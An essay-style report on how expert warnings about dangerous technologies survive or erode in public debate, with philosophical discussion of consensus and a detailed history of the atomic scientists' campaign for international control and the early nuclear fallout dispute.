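# Keeping an expert consensus on a dangerous technology alive in public debate

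## What it means for experts to agree on a risk

Expert consensus on a risk is broad agreement among people with relevant knowledge that a technology or line of research could do serious harm. Experts who reach such agreement often warn the public through an open letter, a report or testimony to a legislature. Some of these warnings shape law for decades, while others drop out of political debate within a few years even though nobody has refuted them.

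Correct warnings are not always the ones that people act on. People who warned early about asbestos were right, but governments failed to act in time. The consequences include hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling asbestos, according to the trade outlet edie in *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. By contrast, in 1974 a committee of American biologists asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms. The colleagues complied, and the safety guidelines that followed changed how the whole field worked and became a condition of funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Paul Berg, who had chaired the committee, said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, though he still thought caution was sensible when they had no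 data. His remark appears in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a survey of such episodes by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

### Agreement, knowledge and what experts will say in public

Philosophers disagree about how much dissent a consensus allows. Aviezer Tucker held that a consensus exists only when no expert dissents. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, rejects this because almost no wide agreement in the history of science has been unanimous. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but universities teach it as fact, doctors rely on it to treat patients, and other scientists largely ignore the deniers. Miller thinks it fair to call this a consensus. From here on, this report follows Miller in using "consensus" to mean broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement on a stated claim among people with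 relevant knowledge.

Finding out whether a consensus exists is hard. According to *Measuring social consensus* (2024), usually a committee declares one or gatekeepers such as editors assert one, and nobody measures what the whole population of scientists accepts. Some researchers have tried to measure it, most famously for climate science. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes an algorithm by Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman that looks for rival clusters in the network of citations between papers. It assumes that authors mostly cite work they agree with. Critics replied that separating approving citations from hostile ones produces different clusters, and a person has to read the papers to do that.

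Agreement among experts does not amount to knowledge. Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study, all paid for by tobacco companies. There is a good chance that the conclusion is false, even though the evidence looks varied and the agreement is complete. He therefore sets three conditions for an outsider to infer truth from consensus: the experts share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms, independent lines of evidence converge, and the people who agree differ in their interests and backgrounds. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Experts may also hide their disagreements to protect their standing or because they think the public cannot cope with uncertainty, as American geneticists did in a 1956 report on radiation.

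Miller treats a scientific consensus as something that a group accepts jointly. Its members let a claim stand as the group's position and defend it in public, whatever each of them privately believes. This suggests a second term for public debate, a *shared account of risk*, which is the description of a danger that most experts would accept in public, including what they say they do not know. If experts leave out their uncertainties, the first of them to mention one in an interview will seem to be breaking ranks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has reviewed climate research since 1988, handles this by writing uncertainty into its text. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that when IPCC authors cannot agree, they use standard phrases tied to scales of likelihood and may set out the competing interpretations.

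Some philosophers doubt that formal efforts to produce agreement add anything. Miriam Solomon, whose argument Miller reports, studied the consensus conferences of the National Institutes of Health and concluded that they are premature when the evidence is insufficient and redundant when it is clear. They help only in the period between, which the organisers usually missed. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel answer that policymakers ask questions that ordinary research never raises, and that somebody has to work out a reasoned reply. Warnings about technology mostly raise questions of that kind, such as whether a legislature should halt a programme, which no laboratory result can settle.

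### The four parts of a warning

A warning combines claims about how the harm would come about (the mechanism), how likely and how bad it would be (the size), how soon it might happen (the timing) and what people should do (the remedy). Experts can agree on one of these without agreeing on another.

In an invented case, a company wants to draw heat from deep rock by pumping hot brine beneath a farming valley. Every hydrologist who looks at the plan agrees that the brine could push arsenic up through old faults and into the wells, but they agree on nothing else. Some expect a dozen bad wells, while others expect the whole valley to lose its water. Some think the damage would take five years and others eighty. Some want a ban, some want steel-lined boreholes, and some would settle for monthly testing. "Experts agree that drilling threatens valley's water" and "Experts split over drilling" are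 both accurate headlines. The company will quote the second and its opponents the first.

Genome-editing researchers broadly agreed that the risks were real but disputed what to do about them, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos whose genomes he had edited, and a group of researchers called for a worldwide moratorium on clinical uses of the technique. Other leading scientists accepted that the problem needed attention but thought a moratorium unnecessary and unhelpful.

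Experts can even accept the same estimate of a risk and still disagree about whether it is tolerable. AI Impacts describes a case from 1999, when newspaper stories raised the fear that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might destroy the Earth. One team of physicists calculated that the chance of a catastrophe from "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter, was at most two in a hundred million, and called this bound safe and stringent. The physicist Adrian Kent multiplied the same number by the world's population and got about 120 expected deaths over ten years. He observed that no one would let a laboratory run an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and proposed limiting the chance of catastrophe to one in a quadrillion per year. Deciding how to respond to a probability depends on what people are willing to risk, which expertise in physics does not settle.

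### Correction and erosion

A shared account of risk can lose influence in two ways. In *correction*, new evidence changes what experts think, and the account changes too. In *erosion*, the account loses public or political standing even though the evidence for it has not weakened.

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, feared that the heat of the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They calculated the danger, found it negligible and went ahead, though their recollections differ on how small it was. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, would have stopped at a chance of about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led its theoretical division, insisted in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible". In both accounts, the fear went away because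 physicists had found a reason to drop it, which was a success of science.

The erosion of a consensus looks much like its correction from outside: the headlines stop, the committee no longer meets, and politicians talk about something else. Anyone who measures success only by whether the consensus survives will count a good correction as a failure and a lasting error as a success. To tell erosion from correction, one has to ask whether expert judgment changed, what evidence changed it, and whether it changed before or after public attention did. The answer may differ from one part of a warning to another. New measurements can shrink the estimated size of a danger while the mechanism behind it still holds, and the public may then hear that the whole warning was a mistake.

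The European Environment Agency has looked for examples of mistaken warnings. The first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contained only what the agency calls false negatives, cases in which nobody took preventive action despite early warnings. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit false positives, cases in which governments took precautions that later proved needless, but received none they thought suitable. For a second volume, researchers reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and found only four clear ones, according to the disaster-risk site PreventionWeb. Irish Environment lists them: US swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight.

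That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. A hostile commentator on Cambridge Network's site objects that a case counted as a false positive only if a government had regulated and the authors were highly confident that the risk was low. The objection is sound, whatever the commentator's politics, because this rule excluded every groundless scare that no government acted on. It is also hard to tell whether a warning was false when the harm never occurs. The agency considered the Y2K computer bug as a possible false alarm for future study, but the lack of serious disruption might mean either that the danger was small or that the repairs worked. The agency's false negatives also aren't all cases of erosion, because many of those warnings never had any political standing to lose.

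### Where a warning persists, and what interferes with it

A consensus about a risk can persist among experts, in press coverage, in public belief, or in a standing rule or panel, and it can last in some of these while failing in others. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes such a split over the polygraph, or lie detector. American courts have mostly excluded polygraph results since the 1920s, when a federal court ruled that scientific evidence must rest on methods that scientists generally accept. Expert reviews in 1983 and 2003 found the science weak and helped keep the results out of court. Meanwhile, newspaper coverage was enthusiastic, and by the 1983 estimate American employers outside the federal government were testing more than a million people a year. The sceptical judgment lasted among experts and in the courts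 but had little effect on employers, and press coverage alone would not have shown that it had survived at all.

*False balance* and *organised doubt* can both make experts look more divided than they are. False balance is coverage that gives a minority view equal weight. A reporter may invite one scientist from each side simply to be fair, but the audience then sees an even split when the profession is divided fifty to one. Researchers have tested experimentally how much this misleads people. Organised doubt is a deliberate effort, usually by an interested party, to make a scientific question look less settled than it is. Wealthy opponents of a finding can keep demanding more scrutiny however strong the evidence becomes. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that climate scepticism began with politically motivated outsiders of this sort, not within science.

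Honest dissenters also demand more scrutiny. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, whose test Miller sets out, would call dissent harmful only when four conditions hold together: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks accepted standards, it guards against producers' risks more than the public's, and those risks fall on different people. Requiring all four protects scientists who are merely stubborn from the charge. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann worry instead that a public that won't act until scientists all agree, which they seldom do, gives experts a reason to silence colleagues who have a point.

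### Who counts as an expert

It is fairly clear whom to ask about a danger that already exists, such as a contaminated well, but when nobody has built the technology yet, the choice of experts can decide the answer. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks. The "AI experts" whom politicians consult are an overlapping set of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. They do understand present systems, but forecasting AGI also depends on beliefs about how technologies develop over decades, and computer scientists have no special training in that. Geoffrey Hinton, among the most cited researchers in the field, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as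 "mildly depressed".

Expert estimates therefore vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to seek them out. Until someone separates these two effects, a panel of safety specialists and a panel drawn from the whole field will probably report different risks, and each will have a claim to represent the expert view.

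Separating the four parts of a warning helps a little here, because they call for different experts. Engineers may know best how a system could fail, but how far the harm would spread and which rule would contain it depend partly on institutions and behaviour. As Issues in Science and Technology notes, scientists have never been good at foreseeing the social and political effects of their inventions.

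The people who build a new system often see what it can do before anyone else, but they also have money, careers and reputations riding on it, which can bias their account of its dangers in either direction. A company may play a danger down to avoid delay, or play it up so that regulation shields it from new competitors, as the investor Marc Andreessen has accused AI executives of doing. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) notes that critics of the biologists in the 1970s asked whether the scientists were regulating themselves to forestall something stricter. Kent's remedy after the collider affair was to include experts with no stake in the experiment. That was practical because plenty of physicists did not work on the collider. It is harder where researchers depend on the industry they would have to judge. Bommasani, who wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to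 organise consensus on AI policy, concedes that the conference relies heavily on the AI industry for funding.

People who build a technology have an interest in it, but that does not make their claims about it false, and excluding them would lose much of the best information. Miller's demand for diversity among the experts looks more workable. When company engineers, academics without company money and researchers in rival countries accept the same statement, no single interest explains their agreement. A hundred signatures from one industry are weaker evidence because the signers may share an interest.

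### The choice of cases

The historical evidence comes mainly from eight disputes: the atomic bomb, nuclear fallout, recombinant DNA, ozone and climate, nuclear winter, gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily), mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules) and artificial intelligence. In each, experts warned in public and left enough of a record to trace what happened. These are also the cases people cite when they argue about new technologies. Vermeer chose his four examples mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy them.

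Choosing cases by fame leaves out warnings that eroded so completely that nobody now remembers them, and those are the cases one would most like to study. Few cases are known to begin with. When AI Impacts searched for occasions on which scientists had weighed whether their own research might bring on a global catastrophe, it found five, one of them AI itself. Eight disputes can show how a particular warning came to last or fade, but not how often warnings do either. Most of the eight also played out in American newspapers, congressional committees and scientific academies, so a pattern common to them may have more to do with the United States than with expertise.

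Analogies between the cases also hold for only some parts of a warning. Vermeer observes that inspectors can monitor fissile material and detect nuclear tests, whereas AI development produces code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Lessons from the bomb about remedies may therefore not apply to AI, even if lessons about publicity do. Earlier cases may also have influenced later ones. In 2017 AI researchers held a conference on the risks of their field at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975, and Sundaram suggests that the AI researchers may have chosen to emulate the biologists. Similarities between two cases may thus arise partly because the later group had read about the earlier one.

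## The atomic scientists and international control, 1945 to 1951

The first warnings about an atomic arms race went privately to heads of government. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to talk to the Soviet Union, then their ally, about the secret bomb project, hoping to prevent an arms race after the war. According to *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021), Churchill responded that Bohr ought to be confined. American scientists on the project took up the same cause in 1945, at first in classified memoranda and then in public. They were right about most of the technical questions, but never got the international control they thought followed from the answers.

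### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the American government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When the news reached the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's branch at the University of Chicago, the physicist James Franck formed a committee of seven to study the question. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of its report, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), and the committee finished it on 11 June.

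Franck and his colleagues opened the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), soon known as the Franck Report, by disclaiming any authority on national or international policy. They nevertheless argued in their summary that scientists abroad already knew the basic facts behind the bomb, so the United States could keep it to itself for a few years at most. Once other governments learned that the Americans had it, they wrote, a nuclear arms race was certain unless there was an effective system of international control. In the body of the report, they added that Russian physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps even if the Americans tried to hide everything. They thought other countries might have bombs within ten years.

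They proposed that the United States demonstrate the weapon on a barren island and offer to renounce it if other nations accepted controls. In a closing appeal, reprinted in La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan*, they wrote that the only other protection they knew of was to scatter the country's major cities and industries. Officials classified the report top secret and released it only years later, according to CERN Courier. In July the physicist Leo Szilard drafted *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), urging restraint in using the bomb, and 68 members of the Chicago laboratory signed it. The petition had no more effect than the report. Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had influence with the government, advised immediate military use. Scientists with much the same technical knowledge were already giving different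 advice about what to do with the bomb.

### From the laboratories to Congress

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August made the weapon public, but most of the project's scientists kept quiet for two more months. Szilard said that the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve". Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, traces the order to General Leslie Groves, the project's military commander, who kept his authority over the laboratories after the war. The silence ended on 3 October, when the War Department released the May-Johnson bill. The scientists read it as a plan to put nuclear research under military control and continue wartime secrecy in peacetime. By the end of the month, people from every major laboratory had met in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Most were young,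 and of 23 delegates at the Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older. Senior figures who already advised the government, such as Oppenheimer, Compton and Enrico Fermi, did not take part.

The bill was effectively dead by December. In January 1946 Senator Brian McMahon introduced another, which put atomic energy under civilian control, and Congress passed an amended version in August. This was the movement's clearest success. The scientists had a specific bill to oppose, a vote to influence, and direct experience of the disputed subject, how to run a nuclear laboratory.

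The scientists lost ground even on McMahon's bill after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic information. Drueding describes how ordinary letters between scientific colleagues came to look like security risks, how such fears shaped the amendments to the bill, and how opponents portrayed scientists who objected as potential spies.

The campaign for international control ran alongside the one in Congress. The Chicago group started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine still published today. In November 1945, 515 scientists at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called for international control, and The Harvard Crimson's *Savants Seek International Atom Control* (1945) reported their reasons. One of the scientists, the guided-missile expert Louis Ridenour, worried less about missiles than about bombs that an enemy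 might hide in peacetime inside a grand piano or a sofa. He said the spying needed to find them would make everyday life almost intolerable. The Federation also compiled *One World or None*, a cheap paperback of essays published in early 1946 that sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*.

Private attempts at persuasion had gone badly. When Oppenheimer met President Truman on 25 October 1945, Truman told him that the Soviets would never build a bomb. Oppenheimer, taken aback, said he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman afterwards told Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, that he never wanted to see Oppenheimer in the office again. Melillo, in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, presents this meeting as the reason the scientists turned to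 the public. That overstates its importance, since the Federation was already forming that week, but the meeting does show how little of the technical argument had reached the President.

### Six statements of fact

In May 1946 Albert Einstein became chairman of a new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which was to raise money for the movement. Its members included Szilard, the chemists Harold Urey and Linus Pauling, and the physicist Hans Bethe. Einstein thought that diplomats depended in the end on what ordinary citizens decided. "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy," he wrote that June. In November the Committee announced a campaign for $1,000,000 to teach the public six statements, which it presented as facts that all atomic scientists accepted. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed them in full. Slightly shortened,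 they were:

1. Countries can now make atomic bombs cheaply and in large numbers, and the bombs will become more destructive.
2. There is no military defence against them, and nobody should expect one.
3. Other nations can rediscover the American processes by themselves.
4. Preparing for atomic war is futile, and the attempt would ruin the social order.
5. If war breaks out, the combatants will use atomic bombs and surely destroy civilisation.
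6. The only solution is international control of atomic energy and, ultimately, the elimination of war.

Physicists and engineers could speak with authority about cost, defence and rediscovery. Outsiders had to take the claim about cheapness on trust, because the government kept production secret, but someone inside the project could check it. The claims that civil defence would wreck a society and that governments at war would use every weapon they had rested on judgments about politics and human behaviour, not on nuclear physics, and the scientists had no special training in making them. The sixth statement combines two remedies, international control and the abolition of war. A country might well accept inspectors in its uranium mines without believing that anyone could abolish war.

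The six statements also give no dates, although Franck's committee had guessed when other countries might get the bomb. A reader could accept all six and still think the problem was a generation away.

Critics often asked the movement's scientists to confine themselves to established fact. Drueding sides with the scientists, arguing that the bomb had made it impossible to separate science cleanly from politics, and that historians and sociologists of science reached the same view some twenty years later. She has a point about the bomb, which involved both physics and policy. But knowing the physics does not ensure agreement on the policy, and within two years the Committee's own members could not agree on it.

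### The plans at the United Nations

When the Committee published its list, the remedy it proposed, international control, was already failing. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the following month the American Secretary of State appointed a committee under Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out a policy. Oppenheimer led the consultants who did most of the work.

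The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving safer work to nations. A reactor or uranium plant that supplies a peaceful programme can also supply a bomb, and inspectors visiting a plant that a nation lawfully runs may not notice the nation diverting material. If nations were barred from running such plants, finding one would immediately show that its owner had broken the rules.

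Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to present the American proposal in June, changed it in important ways. He insisted that violators be punished and that no great power be able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and forgo a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

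Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that this failure had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments expected very different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, that one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American. They still find it striking that a government with a monopoly on the bomb seriously considered giving it up, even though much of the support for doing so was tenuous or cynical.

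If they are right, no publicity campaign in the United States could have saved the plan. Melillo comes close to the opposite view. She calls the campaign the scientists' best hope of using public opinion to keep Truman negotiating, and thinks their failure to back it fully helped make the arms race possible. The dates count against her view, because the radio advertisements at the centre of the campaign began in late summer 1946, after the administration had lost hope. American voters also had no way to put pressure on Stalin.

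### What the public believed

Mian and colleagues report that in the days after Hiroshima, more than 80% of Americans approved of the bombing and almost as many welcomed the invention of the bomb. In an October 1945 poll by the American Institute of Public Opinion, only 17% agreed that bomb-making "should be put under control of the new United Nations Security Council". Melillo cites this figure as one reason the scientists wanted a national advertising campaign.

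A more thorough survey followed in June and August 1946, before and after the American tests at Bikini Atoll. Eberhart (1947) reported the results in the June 1947 issue of the *Bulletin*. Of the respondents, 98% had heard of the bomb, and hardly any doubted its power. But a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in general terms such as working for peace. Those who knew something about it overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, mostly because they thought this meant giving the secret to foreigners.

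The interviewers also asked about two of the claims that the Committee would list that November. The public broadly agreed with the scientists that other countries could build a bomb. About a quarter had no idea how long it would take, but only 2% answered "never" and only 5% said ten years or more. Only a quarter, however, accepted the scientists' claim that there was no defence against the bomb. A third had no opinion, and well over a third expected the United States to develop a defence before any other country had a bomb. Respondents reasoned that scientists clever enough to invent the bomb could surely invent a defence against it. Eberhart suspected, without having checked, that newspapers and radio had treated the two questions quite differently.

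People who accepted a technical claim often drew no conclusions from it. Most of those who opposed United Nations control had just said that other countries would have the bomb fairly soon, and many did not connect the two answers. Half of those interviewed said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only about a quarter admitted to being worried. Yet only one in seven of the unworried thought there was no real threat. Most of the others said that they couldn't do anything about it, or that it was the government's job. One man said that he picked apples for a dollar a bushel and had no need to worry. Eberhart concluded that merely repeating the facts about secrecy and defence would not necessarily make people more concerned.

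The radio campaign repeated its message often. In February 1946 William Higinbotham, who chaired the Federation, asked the War Advertising Council for help, and by that autumn programme hosts were reading announcements on *Quiz Kids*, *Amos 'n' Andy* and Bob Hope's show. They told listeners to read the newspapers and form discussion groups. One announcement compared ignorance about the atom to sitting on a keg of dynamite. Melillo blames the campaign's weakness partly on its failure to tell listeners what they could do to bring about international control. The scientists also could not pay for the pamphlet that was meant to accompany the broadcasts, so frightened listeners had nowhere to turn for detail.

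Between May 1946 and May 1947 the Committee answered many thousands of letters, some of them hostile, according to Oregon State University's *The Response*. By 1948 it had about 15,000 donors, a respectable following but little evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. The polls of 1945 and 1946 used different questions, and the respondents had heard different news, so the results cannot show whether the campaign moved opinion on control. They do show that support was very low in October 1945. In the summer of 1946, when the radio campaign had barely begun, most people still opposed giving the United Nations control of the bomb, among those who knew what it was.

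In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) compared more than 500 American surveys taken between 1938 and 1988 with what governments did. People consistently knew about twice as much about nuclear weapons as about arms control. An opinion held by fewer than half of the public rarely influenced a decision, while support of 60% or more usually did, even when powerful officials opposed it. He also found no sign that attitudes spread from the educated elite to the wider public. If that is right, convincing the readers of the *Bulletin* was not a way to convince the wider public.

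### How the movement came apart

"International control" had at least two meanings. It could mean giving an expanded United Nations power over atomic plants, or creating a world government to which nations surrendered their armies. Urey argued for world government as early as November 1945, in the journal *Science*. According to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive*, four scientists at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the bomb, wrote to 154 public figures, mostly American and British, to ask how to bring about a world government, and received more than 100 replies.

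Einstein's fame helped to raise money, but he was an awkward spokesman. When he proposed that one American, one Briton and one Russian draw up a world constitution, he also spoke several times of keeping or sharing "the secret" of the bomb. TIME's *International* reported that other scientists winced, because they had worked hard to persuade people that there was no lasting secret. By January 1947 he had adopted their position, telling donors in an appeal letter that "there is no secret and there is no defense" (Einstein, 1947).

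As the talks at the United Nations stalled, the Committee expanded its demands. Its members met in Princeton at the end of June 1947 and called for a supranational government strong enough to keep the peace. Urey told the meeting that the talks had made no progress and would make none. He expected the Soviet Union to have a stockpile of bombs in eight years, sooner if it was lucky, and thought that war would then be inevitable. Einstein said that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of humanity. TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947) pointed out that nobody could check this figure scientifically. In a draft letter to donors that July, Einstein wrote that talks confined to atomic energy could not lead to a definitive solution.

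The reasoning behind the escalation was that if nations would not trust one another enough to share uranium mines, perhaps only a common government could make them share. But a world government required even more trust than sharing the mines did. Four leading Soviet scientists also attacked the idea in an open letter about Einstein's "mistaken notions", which the Committee reprinted with his reply in *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948).

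By then the Committee was badly divided. Only eight of its twelve members signed the statement it issued on 12 April 1948, which included remarks on world government. At least one reader, Young (1948), wrote in to praise those remarks as highly realistic. In May the Committee's fundraiser, Harold Oram, advised it to stop asking for money. He said that an appeal needed a public position on the great issues, and that the members had been unable to take one for the past year. They had raised more than $500,000 in two years, about half of what they wanted.

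Other scientists were moving away from international control. Robert Gilpin's history of the period, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, divides scientists into three schools. The control school carried on from the Franck Report. A second school, which Gilpin calls "finite containment", accepted that the United States needed atomic weapons to hold back the Soviet Union but was reluctant to build ever larger ones. Edward Teller, who would help to design the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence belonged to the third, "infinite containment". They held that control would work only in a completely open world, and that the arms race would go on, whatever scientists wished, until the political quarrel was settled. Many in their school wanted the government to declassify nuclear secrets under suitable guarantees. They agreed with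 much of what the control movement said about the danger but rejected international control as the remedy. The government's scientific advisers split openly in 1949 and 1950 over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and Teller would later be Pauling's main opponent in the debate over fallout.

Meanwhile, belonging to the movement was becoming risky. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information, the movement's educational arm, dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee gave other reasons, but Drueding concludes from Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) files that it was trying to rid itself of possible communist influence. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement, or in other causes on the left, found it harder to get the security clearances their jobs required. The best-known case was that of Edward Condon, who ran the National Bureau of Standards.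 The House Committee on Un-American Activities investigated him over his alleged association with spies. It never established guilt, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career.

The movement's organisations began to police themselves, and internal memos told members to separate their political opinions carefully from scientific fact. Drueding sees this as a surrender, and given the pressure behind it she is probably right. But the Committee's list had lacked this distinction in 1946. Teller might well have signed a statement saying only that the secret would not last and that no defence was in sight, and a statement signed by both him and Einstein would have been hard to dismiss as the view of one political faction.

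Money also ran short. The Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1951) reported in June that the organisation had been slightly in debt in April and now had slightly more than nothing. The Federation survived, but the Emergency Committee disbanded in 1951.

### Erosion, or a remedy overtaken by events

The scientists' technical claims held up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck's committee had been about right to expect the American monopoly to last a few years, Urey had probably been too cautious, and Truman had been wrong. The hydrogen bomb soon confirmed that the weapons would become more destructive. The claim that there was no defence remained politically useful for decades. When the US Army proposed to put nuclear-armed missile interceptors in the suburbs, scientists told Congress that the Soviets could easily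 blind and overwhelm them. Mian and colleagues credit that argument with helping to bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such defences.

The political forecasts were less accurate. The war Urey called inevitable has not happened. The Committee had said flatly that if war broke out, atomic weapons would be used, but the United States fought the Korean War, which began in 1950, to a truce without using them. The Committee's members were presumably thinking of a war between great powers, and that forecast remains untested because no such war has happened since. Some of the ordinary people in Eberhart's survey had guessed that governments would not dare to start a war in which either side might use such a weapon. She thought they hoped this more than they believed it, but so far their guess has been more accurate than Urey's prediction.

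International control lost nearly all its political standing between 1946 and 1950, but it is hard to call this erosion in the strict sense, because the order of events suggests that the spy scares and loyalty investigations were not the cause. The administration had given up on control by the middle of 1946, before most of the trouble over clearances began, so the investigations cannot explain why the Baruch Plan failed. Some scientists also changed their minds in response to evidence. By September 1947, Oppenheimer had learned something about Soviet intentions that no physicist could have known in 1945. He still called the control proposals sound, but he told an audience at the National War College that the basis for agreement with the Soviet Union was disappearing.

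So the better reading is that the Cold War made international control unachievable, but the scientists' technical account survived. Part of the idea of control also survived in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects civil nuclear programmes with far weaker powers than Acheson and Lilienthal wanted.

The loyalty investigations eroded scientists' freedom to say in public what they thought should be done. A physicist who might lose his clearance for defending international control had good reason to keep quiet, whether or not he still believed in it. So nobody can tell from scientists' silence after 1947 how many had changed their minds.

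## The dispute over nuclear fallout, 1954 to 1963

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what its designers expected and about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Ash up to two inches deep settled on inhabited atolls downwind. Some fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, about 85 miles away, and its 23 crewmen came home two weeks later with severe radiation sickness. Jennifer Caron's article in Engineering & Science, the magazine of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), describes the alarm that followed. Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that both developed American bombs and oversaw radiation safety. On 31 March he tried to calm the alarm, saying that radiation from the tests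 had risen slightly in parts of the United States but was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way to human beings".

The campaigners for international control had warned of a possible war, but fallout was already landing in peacetime. A Geiger counter on a roof in California could detect it.

A bomb that splits uranium or plutonium atoms leaves radioactive fragments behind. A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms, which is much cleaner, but it needs a fission bomb to set it off. In Bravo, an outer layer of uranium added a great deal more fission. The heavier debris lands near the explosion within hours. The rest can rise into the stratosphere and fall all over the world for years, and only the long-lived substances are still dangerous when it lands. Biologists worried most about strontium-90, which takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity.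 The body treats it much like calcium, so it passes from soil to grass to milk and then into bones, where it irradiates the marrow.

The difference between local and global fallout made it easy to mislead people without lying. In 1957 the British Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, promised the House of Commons that Britain's coming tests would be high air bursts without heavy fallout. That was true near the test site, but a committee of scientists pointed out in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957) that exploding a bomb at high altitude increases the amount of fallout that spreads around the world.

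### Whether there was a safe dose

Strauss took it for granted that radiation has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. Many poisons have one, because the body can break down small amounts. The rival view, now known as the linear no-threshold assumption, holds that harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses, so a tenth of the dose would harm a tenth as many people.

Geneticists had good reason to prefer the second view. Hermann Muller had found in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose. In 1954 Alfred Sturtevant, a Caltech geneticist, said in a public address that a threshold for mutations was extremely unlikely in any higher organism, including people. He proposed no remedy and said the benefits of testing might still be worth the risk.

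In June 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council each published a review of the evidence. The Academy's geneticists agreed that any dose to the reproductive organs would produce some mutations, nearly all harmful. Six of them settled on a best estimate of the number of mutations, but thought the true figure might be ten times higher or lower. The geneticists kept part of their disagreement from the public. They also urged doctors to cut back on X-rays, which were giving the average American a far larger dose than bomb tests were.

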